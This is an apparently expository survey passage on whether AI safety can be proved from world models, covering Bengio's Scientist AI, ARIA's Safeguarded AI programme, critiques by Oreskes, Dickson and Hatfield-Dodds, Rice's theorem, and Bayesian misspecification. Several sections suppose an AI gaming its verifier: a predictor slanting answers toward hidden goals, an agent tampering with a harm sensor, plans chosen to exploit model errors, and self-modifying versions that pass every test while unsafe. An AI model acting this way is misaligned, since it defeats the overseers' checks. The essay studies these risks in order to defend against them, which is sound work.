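They tested these rules on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that exploded if a payout went above a threshold. The player started with 1,024 equally weighted theories about the payouts, one of them correct. With $\alpha$ close to 1, the rule usually underestimated the risk of dangerous actions, and at values in between 0 and 1 it performed much like simple averaging. To be 95% sure of keeping the true theory, the player needs $\alpha$ below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. Even in this tiny world, with the true theory among the candidates, an $\alpha$ that close to zero made the rule block nearly every action, so the player rarely died but won very little.

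A realistic set of theories would make this worse. If starting weights halve with every bit of a theory's length, as in Solomonoff induction, a true theory of only 100 bits starts with a weight of about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. The list would then have to include theories that are almost completely implausible, and under some of them nearly any action would be harmful.

The Bayesian version also requires more of its model than sound abstraction does. A range of stopping distances can be sound even if nobody knows the true theory of tyres, but the Bayesian theorems require the true theory to be in the set. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent smaller than its world generally cannot meet that condition. Bengio and colleagues recognise the difficulty, and say that deriving similar bounds from theories that explain only part of the data is an open problem.

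Data may also fail to distinguish two theories that differ in a way that matters. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when a sensor records harm. Both make the same predictions as long as the sensor works, however much data the system collects. A small enough $\alpha$ will probably keep both on the list until the sensor first fails. If the true theory counts tampering with the sensor as harm, keeping that theory on the list means the system can avoid tampering.

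### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio has since developed the idea into a plan for a whole AI system, which he, Cohen and colleagues call Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). According to the summary in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), the long-term plan is to train a world model and an inference machine from scratch to approximate the Bayesian distribution over theories. The resulting system could help with research or act as a guardrail that checks the actions of other AI agents, however they were built.

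The latest version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), addresses a different danger, that the predictor itself might develop goals and slant its answers to achieve them. It proposes two precautions. The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training also never rewards the predictor for the effects its answers have on the world. A guardrail withholds any answer that the predictor rates as too risky to give.

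The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R.$$

If all possible predictors are grouped by how badly they score on the training objective, $R$ is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training, and $C$ is the most by which training could multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is small because serious harm would require a predictor to underestimate risks in a coordinated way over many questions, and that $C$ is small because training doesn't reward doing so. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is a proof. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero, the non-profit where Bengio leads this research, calls the result a formal case that rests on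 assumptions and "not an absolute guarantee".

The theorem also measures danger by the Bayesian distribution that the predictor is trained to match, not by the true world. If the data contain no sign that a chemical is toxic, a perfectly honest predictor might approve its release. Bengio and colleagues treat whether the data reveal the relevant hazards as a separate question. If its assumptions hold, their result gives a reason to trust the predictor's honesty, but an honest predictor can still have an incomplete model.

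### How the guarantee weakens over time

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for what a proof is worth when the world model might be wrong. Suppose the verifier has proved that a property holds for $n$ steps according to the model. Suppose also that at each step, if the model has been right so far, the chance that it is wrong is at most $e$. The chance that it is right at every step is then at least $(1-e)$ multiplied by itself $n$ times, so

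$$P(\text{the property holds for } n \text{ steps}) \ge (1-e)^n.$$

For $e = 0.0001$, or one error in 10,000 steps, the results are as follows.

| Steps | Probability that the property holds |
|---|---|
| 100 | at least 99% |
| 1,000 | at least 90% |
| 10,000 | at least 37% |
| 100,000 | at least 0.005% |

A controller that makes ten decisions a second completes 10,000 steps in under 17 minutes. The figures are minimums, because an error in the model does not always cause an accident. If the car in the earlier example took 53 metres to stop, the model would be wrong, but the car would still stop 7 metres short of the obstacle.

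The formula is only as reliable as the value used for $e$, which can be estimated by testing. If a model makes no errors in $N$ independent test steps, under the same conditions as in use, we can be 95% confident that $e$ is below about $3/N$. Confirming that $e$ is below about 0.0001 therefore takes 30,000 steps, or 50 minutes at ten steps a second. A guarantee at the 90% level for a whole year of operation requires roughly thirty years of testing without an error, which thirty cars could complete in one year.

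With that much testing, engineers could count crashes and get a similar figure without any proof. But a crash record applies to only one version of one AI, while a tested model of brakes and roads can be reused for every controller proposed later. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this to spread the cost of safety over many systems.

Testing also brings back the assumption that conditions stay the same, which they criticize in purely empirical methods. Their example is a self-driving car that has covered a million miles safely. If other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, that record is no longer good evidence that the car is safe. They say that developers of powerful AI should assume conditions will change, because the AI itself will help change them.

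A capable AI may cause an even greater problem if it searches through thousands of plans for one that the verifier will accept, because it may find the rare plans for which the model is wrong. An error rate of one in 10,000 for ordinary actions is a poor guide to the error rate for actions chosen this way. Bengio and colleagues raise a version of this worry when they ask how to ensure that an agent has not learned to exploit loopholes in the system that estimates its risk.

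Physics could also justify a very small value of $e$ for the basic laws, but not for a sensor that might be dirty. Experts could estimate $e$ from experience, though such estimates are hard to check when errors are rare. A Bayesian system could calculate $e$, but only from the theories in its set.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving an AI for a short period and then verifying it again with fresh observations. This keeps the ranges in the model narrow and the proofs manageable. Short approvals alone do not stop the risk from building up, since ten periods of 1,000 steps still give a minimum of 37%. Stopping it requires detecting the model's errors and recovering from them, so the proposal adds monitoring during use and a simpler backup controller. With a good backup, the verifier may only need to prove that the AI will not, in the next few steps, put the system in a state from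 which the backup could not rescue it.

### Whether the world is too complex to model

An obvious objection is that chaos and complexity make a sufficiently accurate world model impossible to build, even in principle. Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies of unequal strength.

They point out that a model can include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model leads to a weaker guarantee. This is a good answer to anyone who demands exact prediction. Nobody can predict how a tossed coin will land, but a model that allows both heads and tails is sound. But the answer only covers uncertainty that somebody has put into the model. The range of 25 to 52 metres accounted for wet roads but not ice, and nothing in the proof would have revealed the omission. The verifier can also prove less and less as the ranges widen to allow for everything anyone can imagine.

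They also argue that an AI could pose a serious danger to humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require that sufficiently accurate models of the world be possible. This shows that the world is not too unpredictable to model, but it doesn't show that people can build the model a guarantee needs. An AI needs a model that is good enough for the plan it follows, and it can adjust the plan along the way, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything that might go wrong. The AI's own model might also be in a form that nobody can audit.

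Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every approach to AI safety depends on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model makes these beliefs explicit. This is an advantage, because if the assumption "no ice" is written down, a regulator in Norway can object to it. But explicit assumptions can still be false, so this is a reason to write a model, but it doesn't show that the model will be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues add that if no model is accurate enough to ensure some property, presumably no other method can ensure it either. That is reasonable if "ensure" means prove. But people often have good evidence for things they cannot model. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked.

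### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to put the idea into practice, with David Dalrymple as its first director. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the original goal as a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in a particular application, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials. ARIA intended to give £18 million of the budget to a non-profit that would develop the necessary machine learning.

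ARIA cancelled that part in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple says every leading model of the past year was more capable than he had expected. A dedicated team therefore seemed much less valuable, because ordinary commercial models would probably soon have many of the abilities it was meant to develop. The agency decided instead to expand its mathematical tools so they could also help people verify software and hardware. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

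ARIA later dropped a planned funding call for applications that control physical systems, but existing projects were to continue. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme was meant to demonstrate a safer way to release powerful AI than as a general-purpose chatbot. ARIA had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but they did. The programme is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Nora Ammann has taken over as director, and Dalrymple has become a technical advisor.

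In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann confirms that the £18 million went to tooling. She also now considers it less likely that countries will agree in time to release powerful AI only through gatekeepers. The programme now aims to have many AI agents write software and other designs, along with proofs that the designs are correct. As this work grows, she writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". If a small, reliable program checks every proof, people no longer need to trust the AI that found it. They still have to decide whether the specification requires the right thing and whether the assumptions are true. Part of the programme is meant to help them do this.

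ARIA changed course because of the speed of AI progress and the prospects for international agreement, so the change is not evidence that guarantees based on world models fail. It does move the work to where such guarantees are easiest to obtain, because a program's behaviour follows from its code and the hardware that runs it, and engineers can describe both far more precisely than a city street. There is also a strong precedent in an earlier American defence programme, where formally verified software, including the operating system core seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with a crew.

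Ammann still hopes to extend the methods to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. For scientific models of subjects such as climate, epidemics and the economy, she suggests the goal of verification may have to change "from correctness to consistency". A proof of consistency would show that the parts of a climate model do not contradict one another, but scientists would still have to compare the model's forecasts with the weather.

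## The position that a model can be tested but never proved true of the world

Comparing a climate model's forecasts with the weather can show that the model is wrong but can't prove it right, because the next forecast may fail. Some philosophers, scientists and engineers conclude that people can test a model of the world and gain confidence in it, but can only prove things about the model itself.

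In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, that is, show that it is true. The paper appeared when US officials were using computer models to judge whether Yucca Mountain in Nevada would be a safe place to store nuclear waste. Scientists and regulators often called such models "verified" or "validated". Oreskes and colleagues accept that people can prove the purely mathematical parts of a model correct. But people can only confirm the model as a whole, by finding that its predictions agree with observations, and confirmation is always partial.

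### Open systems

A proof needs a closed system, in which nothing matters except what the premises state. Oreskes and colleagues give the example of someone who says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but the speaker goes out because their mother has died. The statement was sincere, but it left out a circumstance that mattered.

Models of nature leave things out too. A groundwater model needs a value for how easily water flows through the rock at every point, but geologists can measure this only at a few boreholes. Each measurement covers a small patch of rock, while one cell of the model may be kilometres wide. Drilling enough holes to measure everything could change how the water flows.

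Modellers therefore adjust the uncertain values until the model reproduces the water levels measured so far. Some hold back part of the data for a later test. According to Oreskes and colleagues, the model usually does badly on this test and the modellers adjust it again, so they end up fitting the model to the test data too. The same thing happens if developers keep changing a learned world model until it does well on its test data.

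A model that fits past data well may also predict the future poorly. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared the forecasts of such models with what later happened. None of the forecasts was accurate, typically because the modellers had misunderstood the system or had not foreseen an important change, such as a change in climate.

### Why the same data fit different models

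A failed prediction shows that something in the model is wrong, but not which part. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued early in the twentieth century that a hypothesis can be used to predict something only in combination with other assumptions, such as those about how the measuring instruments work, and any of these could be wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates this with two planets. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, and astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan. There was no such planet, and the fault lay in Newton's theory. The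 philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's argument to all knowledge. In his view, people can hold on to any belief, whatever they observe, if they change enough of their other beliefs.

A successful prediction leaves a similar doubt, because more than one model may have made it. Suppose a town pumps 10 million cubic metres of water a year from an aquifer (a layer of rock that holds water), and the water level falls by 1 metre every year. A simple model of the aquifer is

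$$\text{fall per year} = \frac{P - R}{S},$$

where $P$ is the volume pumped in a year, $R$ is the volume of rain that refills the aquifer in a year, and $S$ is the volume the aquifer loses for each metre the level falls. Nobody has measured $R$ or $S$. Here are two models that fit all the data, with volumes in millions of cubic metres:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Rain per year, $R$ | 4 | 7 |
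| Volume per metre, $S$ | 6 | 3 |
| Change in level with pumping at 10 | falls 1 m a year | falls 1 m a year |
| Change in level with pumping at 20 | falls 2.7 m a year | falls 4.3 m a year |
| Change in level with no pumping | rises 0.7 m a year | rises 2.3 m a year |

If model A is right, model B contains two errors, too much rain and too little storage, which cancel out as long as the town keeps pumping at the same rate. Oreskes and colleagues warn that there is often no way to know that errors have cancelled. Fifty more years of measurements at the same pumping rate would not reveal the errors here, while a year at a different rate would, but only if $R$ and $S$ are constant. A third model, in which $S$ changes with depth, might fit the measurements at both rates and then fail at greater depths.

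Philosophers call this problem underdetermination. It does not make the data useless. Every version of the formula that fits the data has $S = 10 - R$, so if the town doubles its pumping, the yearly fall in metres will be

$$\frac{20 - R}{10 - R} = 1 + \frac{10}{10 - R}.$$

This is at least 2 metres for any amount of rain from 0 up to 10 million cubic metres. The town can therefore predict a fall of at least 2 metres a year without knowing which version is right. It can't set an upper limit, because the fall grows without limit as $R$ approaches 10. A safety guarantee needs limits like these, which don't require a unique model. But the lower limit still depends on the formula, which the data support but don't prove.

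The philosopher of science John Norton (2003) argues in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?* that the claim that all evidence underdetermines every theory is little more than speculation, based on too simple a view of how evidence supports theories. Two theories can both fit the data even though the data support one much better than the other. Oreskes and colleagues also accept that confirmation comes in degrees and grows with the number and variety of successful tests.

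Their main argument applies to every claim about nature, as they acknowledge: "we can never verify a scientific hypothesis of any kind". It therefore counts no more against a groundwater model than against the calculations for a bridge, though the two may differ in how much evidence supports them. Oreskes and colleagues also conclude that models are valuable mainly as guides to further research. The lack of a proof does not establish this, since people have good reason to rely on many unproved models. The five failed forecasts are better evidence for it, but only for the kind of model used to make them.

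Some of the dispute is about words. In *Testing ecological models*, Rykiel (1996) found that some ecologists called validation essential while others called it impossible. Engineers tend to use "verification" more narrowly, for checking that a program solves its equations correctly. In *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, Babuška and Oden (2006) say that people can do this with high confidence, and that the main difficulty is checking whether the equations describe the physical system.

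### Dickson's limitations

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, makes a similar argument about plans to prove AI systems safe. In the boldest of these plans, *Provably safe systems*, the physicist Max Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) claim that the only way to guarantee safe, controlled artificial general intelligence is to build AI systems that provably meet human requirements, and that this will soon be technically feasible. Dickson also criticises a related proposal, by Dalrymple and colleagues, to base safety guarantees on world models.

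Dickson's basic point is that proofs are about symbols. Before NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a tool called PropCheck to prove that bugs would not make the lander's software fail. Their proofs did not cover parachutes, dust or faulty transistors. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

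To prove more, engineers would need precise rules for the physical world, and Dickson says physics, chemistry and biology are far from having a complete set. Even if Omohundro is right that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday conditions, the calculation would be enormous. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell of 2 billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complex, and a virus may take years to cause harm.

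Society is even harder to model. Suppose the specification requires that a chatbot never misinform anyone. Its developers cannot know whether a reader will keep a reply private or quote it in a political speech, so they don't know whose minds to model. They would also struggle to define misinformation, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

A simulation also has to start from the actual state of the world. Dickson cites a team at Google that spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At the same rate, a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes, and the map would describe only one person's brain at one time.

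Dickson expects AI to help find proofs, but to do much less for building models and collecting data until it far surpasses human experts, by which time it would be too late. The prediction about proofs has held up well. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reports that the success rate of automatic program verification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. The prediction about models is harder to judge from such figures, because the programs came with precise specifications, which biology lacks.

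The last limitation Dickson describes is that a proof of safety doesn't show that a particular machine matches the one in the proof. Anyone can check the mathematics, but someone who receives a DNA synthesis machine with such a proof also has to know that the machine has no hidden circuits or manufacturing faults. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine that runs it at all. Dickson concludes that such proofs would need intensive and continuous physical inspections.

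These limitations apply most strongly to a proof that a machine will never cause any harm. A narrower specification may require modeling far less of the world. Omohundro says that he and Tegmark proposed that a biosafety board list approved DNA sequences and that the proof show only that the machine makes no others. They did not propose to calculate which sequences are safe. This avoids simulating the human body, but the proof would not reveal a mistake in the board's list. Dickson also says that supporters mostly promise a failure rate of zero, but Dalrymple and colleagues would accept an upper bound on the probability of harm.

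### Whether a proof only moves the problem

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests programs by searching for inputs that break them. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says he likes formal verification but thinks its supporters claim too much. He objects that when you prove an AI is safe according to a world model, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because he would still need convincing that the model matches the world closely enough. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

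The objection is right that the model still has to be checked, but checking the model can be easier than checking the AI. Without a proof, engineers who want to trust a self-driving car have to consider everything its neural network might do. If they have a proof based on a range of stopping distances, they have to check that range, which they can do on a test track. A proof helps much less when the model is as hard to check as the AI, which is probably true of a model of how millions of readers will react to a chatbot.

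*Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) suggests designing a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick. A commenter asks whether an electronic key that senses pressure and adjusts its own shape would count as a pick. If the specification omits such a device, the proof may be correct and the device might still open the lock. Omohundro agrees that "any formal security claim will always be relative to a specified class of attackers", and would use a broader class where the stakes are higher. The commenter thinks proofs are useful because they move the discussion to whether the proof is correct and whether it proves the right thing.

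### A system that passes every test

Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds argue mostly from practical difficulties. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) proves a theorem about an AI that keeps modifying itself while a verifier tests each version for a safety property. Under certain assumptions, there is always a sequence of versions that pass every test even though every version violates the property.

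The construction is short. Suppose a safe system must double any whole number it receives, and on day $t$ the verifier tests a finite set of numbers $O(t)$, such as those from 0 to $1{,}000t$. The version for that day computes

$$f_t(w) = \begin{cases} 2w & \text{if } w \text{ is in } O(t), \\ 7 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The model passes all the day's tests but is wrong about every number outside the set, because it answers 7, which is never double a whole number. The next day the verifier tests 1,000 more numbers, and the new version gets those right as well. However long this continues, the verifier will have tested only finitely many of the infinitely many numbers, so the latest version can still be wrong about the rest.

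The theorem assumes the verifier judges a system only by its answers to the test inputs. A verifier that read the program above would find the instruction to answer 7. The theorem also assumes a fixed rule determines the test inputs in advance, so the system can be built around them. If the verifier instead drew 1,000 inputs at random from those that users send, a system that was wrong on 1% of them would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing. But a system that was wrong on one input in a billion would almost certainly pass.

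Another assumption is that there are infinitely many possible inputs. A verifier could try every 20-bit input, since there are only about a million, but this soon becomes impossible as inputs get larger. Even a black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels has about $10^{236}$ possible versions.

The theorem also requires the verifier to be what Gumbau Mezquita calls faithful, meaning that it approves any system that answers all the test inputs correctly. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a verifier without this property either approves nothing or rejects some correct behaviour. But rejecting some safe systems may be acceptable. A verifier that also requires a proof will reject safe systems that come without one, and the theorem does not apply to it.

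Finally, the theorem allows the system to modify itself in any way that a program could carry out. A designer could instead allow only changes that provably preserve the safety property. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that such restrictions can avoid the paper's related impossibility results, while somewhat reducing the system's ability to improve itself.

The theorem shows only that such a sequence of versions exists, and Gumbau Mezquita says that whether a real system ever behaves this way is an empirical question. Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved similarly. In 2015 the company admitted that their software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to rely on predictable tests alone. Dalrymple and colleagues also distrust testing, which is one of their reasons for wanting proofs.

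### Rice's theorem and systems built for checking

A verifier that reads programs faces a different limit. Rice's theorem, from 1953, concerns what a program does rather than how it is written. If some programs have a given property of this kind and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example in which the one forbidden act is opening a safe. A program searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and opens the safe if it finds one, so the program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. Similarly, for any harmless program $Q$, the instructions "run $Q$, then open the safe" are safe exactly when $Q$ never halts. A checker that was right about every program could therefore determine whether any given program halts, and Alan Turing proved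 that no program can do this.

Pérez-Acle also proves that it is harder to establish that a program never opens the safe than that it does. Anyone can confirm that a program opens the safe by running it until it does, but no method can confirm every program that never opens the safe without also approving one that does. Scientific theories are similar in that a failed prediction can count against them but no number of successes can prove them. The comparison holds only partly, because many individual programs can be proved never to open the safe, while no general claim about nature can be proved in that way.

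Adding more rules does not remove the limit. Pérez-Acle shows that any $n$-bit set of rules that never approves an unsafe program must also fail to approve some safe program of about $n$ bits, much as Legg's theorem links a predictor's power to its size. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and recommends that each system come with its own certificate, so that no fixed verifier has to check every system without help.

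Engineers reply that they do not need to judge every program. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge made this point in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), after the press reported that a paper using Rice's argument had ruled out safe superintelligence. The response notes that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Pérez-Acle's experiments with 2.2 million random programs suggest that the hard cases come from adversaries and are not typical.

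Engineers can also write programs in a form that is easier to check. Many programming languages have type systems, which restrict what programmers may write so that a compiler can prove certain properties before the program runs. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) describes this as giving up some flexibility for reliability. For example, if a language allows only loops with a fixed number of repeats, every program in it halts.

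*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI systems from parts and operations that provably preserve the required property. A trained neural network may not have such a structure, but an engineer can add a filter. A program called a judge checks each output, and the system replaces any output the judge rejects with one it is known to accept. If the network and the judge always halt, every output of the system satisfies the judge, regardless of how the network works internally.

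This is a sound answer to Rice's theorem, but it does not answer the objections of Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds. A judge can easily check that a number lies between 0 and 1, but it needs a model of the patient to check that a medical recommendation will not harm that patient. Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty.

### What the two sides accept and where they part

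Both sides accept that a proof about a model applies to the world only if the model is right in the respects the proof uses. They also agree that observations can support a model without proving it true. Neither side thinks a checker for all programs is possible, and both value proofs about software. Dickson wants engineers to keep using tools like PropCheck, and Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified programs.

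Dalrymple and colleagues, Tegmark and Omohundro think that, for AI systems able to do serious harm, people can build and check a world model well enough for a proof based on it to deserve more trust than testing and expert analysis alone. Dickson thinks this is not achievable in the near term for most of the threats that matter, and Hatfield-Dodds doubts that it is the best use of the effort. The theorems of Rice and Gumbau Mezquita do not settle this disagreement, because it concerns particular models of particular systems. Such a proof may well be possible for a car's brakes but not for a chatbot's effect on an election.

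## What errors a limited model must make and how they grow

A model of a car's brakes can leave out most of the city and still predict correctly where the car will stop. Other omissions do more harm. In some systems a small error doubles every week, and an agent that uses a model to choose actions tends to pick ones the model is wrong about. The harm therefore depends on how the system behaves and how the model is used, as well as on the model's size.

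### The least that a model can leave unexplained

In 1974 Andrey Kolmogorov proposed a way to measure how well a model of a given size can fit one particular piece of data. He left only a few lines about it in writing. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, worked out the theory. A model here is a finite set $S$ of strings that includes the actual data $x$, and its size $K(S)$ is the length of the shortest program that lists the whole set. Someone who has the model still needs about $\log_2 |S|$ bits to say which member of the set is the real one. The structure function gives the smallest number of bits that a model of at most $\alpha$ bits can leave unexplained:

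$$h_x(\alpha) = \min \{\log_2 |S| : x \in S,\ K(S) \le \alpha\}.$$

Suppose a machine prints 1,000 bits. Every odd-numbered bit is a 1, and every even-numbered bit records the toss of a fair coin. The following comparison of some models of the string uses made-up but plausible program lengths.

| Model | Size in bits | Bits left unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any string of 1,000 bits | 20 | 1,000 | 1,020 |
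| Every odd position is 1 | 50 | 500 | 550 |
| The same, plus the first 100 tosses | 150 | 400 | 550 |
| The exact string | 550 | 0 | 550 |

The second model is 30 bits longer than the first and explains 500 more bits of the data. After that, each extra bit explains only one more, because the model is just storing coin tosses. The 50-bit model is the smallest one that reaches the lowest total, so it is what Vereshchagin and Vitányi call the minimal sufficient statistic. They treat its length as the amount of meaningful information in the data, and the remaining 500 bits as noise. A smaller model misses part of the pattern, while a larger one fits the noise, which doesn't help predict the next string the machine prints.

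The 50-bit model's predictions are far from exact, but nobody could have used the missing 500 bits to predict anything else. In a case like this, the model's incompleteness leads only to errors that chance would have caused anyway.

Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that not all data are so convenient, because the structure function can take almost any shape within a few basic limits. For example, there are strings of a million bits that a 500,000-bit program can print, but for which a 400,000-bit model leaves about 600,000 bits unexplained. That is no better than storing 400,000 bits of the string. A modeller who stopped at 400,000 bits would mistake the rest for noise, although a somewhat larger model would explain all of it. As with the sequences in Legg's theorem, the proof shows that such strings exist but not that any physical process produces them.

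A modeller also can't measure how far a model falls short. An endless search through programs will eventually find the best model of each size, but the modeller never knows when it has. How well that model fits is even harder to determine, because no program can approach the value steadily from above or from below.

### Accepting some error

Most users do not need the data back exactly. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, ask how short a description $y$ can be if it only has to come within a distance $\delta$ of the data:

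$$r_x(\delta) = \min \{K(y) : d(x,y) \le \delta\}.$$

The user chooses the distance $d$ and so decides what counts as an error. For a music file, a sensible distance gives little weight to changes in frequencies that people cannot hear. For a picture of rain, it may be enough to transmit that the picture shows rain and let the receiver draw the drops at random. With a distance chosen to suit a purpose, we can measure in bits how much information is enough for that purpose.

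A limit on the size of a description can even help, by keeping out noise. In *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, De Rooij and Vitányi compressed a picture of a simple cross with artificial noise added. Because algorithmic complexity cannot be computed, they replaced it with the output length of a compression program similar to bzip2. Reproducing the noisy picture exactly took about 3,100 bits. The best description of about 250 bits left out almost all of the noise and differed from the clean cross in only three pixels. Longer descriptions were further from the clean cross because they began to include the noise.

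A model's error can drop suddenly as the model grows. Vereshchagin and Vitányi construct a kind of string for which this happens. If such a string is a million bits long, descriptions just under about 82,000 bits get a third of its bits wrong, and descriptions just over that length get only a sixth wrong. The builders of a model may therefore have no warning that a slightly larger one could make half as many errors.

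### A learner whose hypotheses are all false

A learner that can't store the true hypothesis has to choose among false ones. Suppose a Bayesian learner watches a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.3 and that it is 0.6, with equal starting weights. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by $0.6/0.3 = 2$, and each tail multiplies them by $0.4/0.7 = 4/7$. After 50 heads and 50 tails the odds are

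$$2^{50} \times \left(\tfrac{4}{7}\right)^{50} = \left(\tfrac{8}{7}\right)^{50} \approx 794.$$

After 1,000 tosses, half of them heads, the learner is almost certain of a false hypothesis, with odds of about $10^{29}$ to 1 in its favour. Luck can reverse the outcome early on. A run of 100 tosses favours 0.3 if it has fewer than 45 heads, which happens about 14% of the time. Such reversals become very rare as the tosses accumulate.

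Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) showed that in the general case, under certain conditions, the learner's probability ends up confined to a set of hypotheses that depends on the true source and the hypotheses available. Kleijn and van der Vaart's *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006) proved a broad version in which the probability gathers near the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence is the average extra error per observation, on the logarithmic measure used for Solomonoff induction. For the fair coin, it is 0.029 bits per toss for the hypothesis 0.6 and 0.126 bits for 0.3, so the probability gathers on 0.6.

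The learner's guarantee still holds, because its total error is never more than one bit above that of its better hypothesis, but its forecasts have become worse. Before the first toss, averaging the two hypotheses gives a 45% chance of heads, 5 points from the true 50%. After 1,000 tosses the forecast is 60%, which is 10 points off. A gambler who follows that forecast would pay up to 60p for a ticket that pays £1 on heads, and at that price would lose an average of 10p per ticket.

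A fixed average with a weight of one third on 0.3 and two thirds on 0.6 would forecast exactly 0.5. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends a similar method, called stacking, when all the candidate models may be false and only the predictions matter. Stacking chooses the weights by how well the combination predicts data held back for testing. With enough tosses, it would find weights close to one third and two thirds.

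If two false hypotheses are equally far from the truth, the learner tends to become nearly certain of one of them. For the fair coin, suppose the hypotheses are that the probability of heads is 0.4 or 0.6. The odds depend only on the number of heads minus the number of tails, and each extra head multiplies the odds in favor of 0.6 by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, a difference of 100 is typical, which gives odds of about $4 \times 10^{17}$ to 1 for one hypothesis or the other. Autzen (2018), in *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, proves a similar result for a learner who believes that the coin is noticeably biased but doesn't know in which direction. In the limit, the learner becomes certain of one direction, and each is equally likely. With more tosses, the learner can swing from near-certainty in one hypothesis to near-certainty in the other, so the probabilities need never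 settle down.

Autzen considers this an unattractive feature of Bayesian inference. It is also a reason not to read the probabilities as a measure of how good a model is. *Robust model selection using likelihood as data* (2026) points out that a model may get a high probability only because the alternatives are worse.

### Noticing that every hypothesis is false

More data generally do not remove the error that arises when the truth is missing from the hypotheses a model considers. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) contrasts this error with the effect of badly chosen starting weights, which usually fades as data accumulate.

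A simple check would expose the faulty coin models. If the chance of heads were 0.6, then 1,000 tosses should give about 600 heads, with a standard deviation of about 15, so 500 heads would be more than six standard deviations below that. The learner can't detect this from its odds, which only compare the two hypotheses with each other. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* therefore advises an automated scientist to keep testing whether even its preferred model is adequate.

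Statisticians can also slow the learner's updates by raising the probability of the data under each hypothesis to a power $w$ below 1, as Jewson describes. With $w = 0.1$, the odds after 100 tosses are only about 2 to 1. They still reach 800 to 1 after 1,000 tosses, so a fixed $w$ delays the overconfidence but doesn't remove it.

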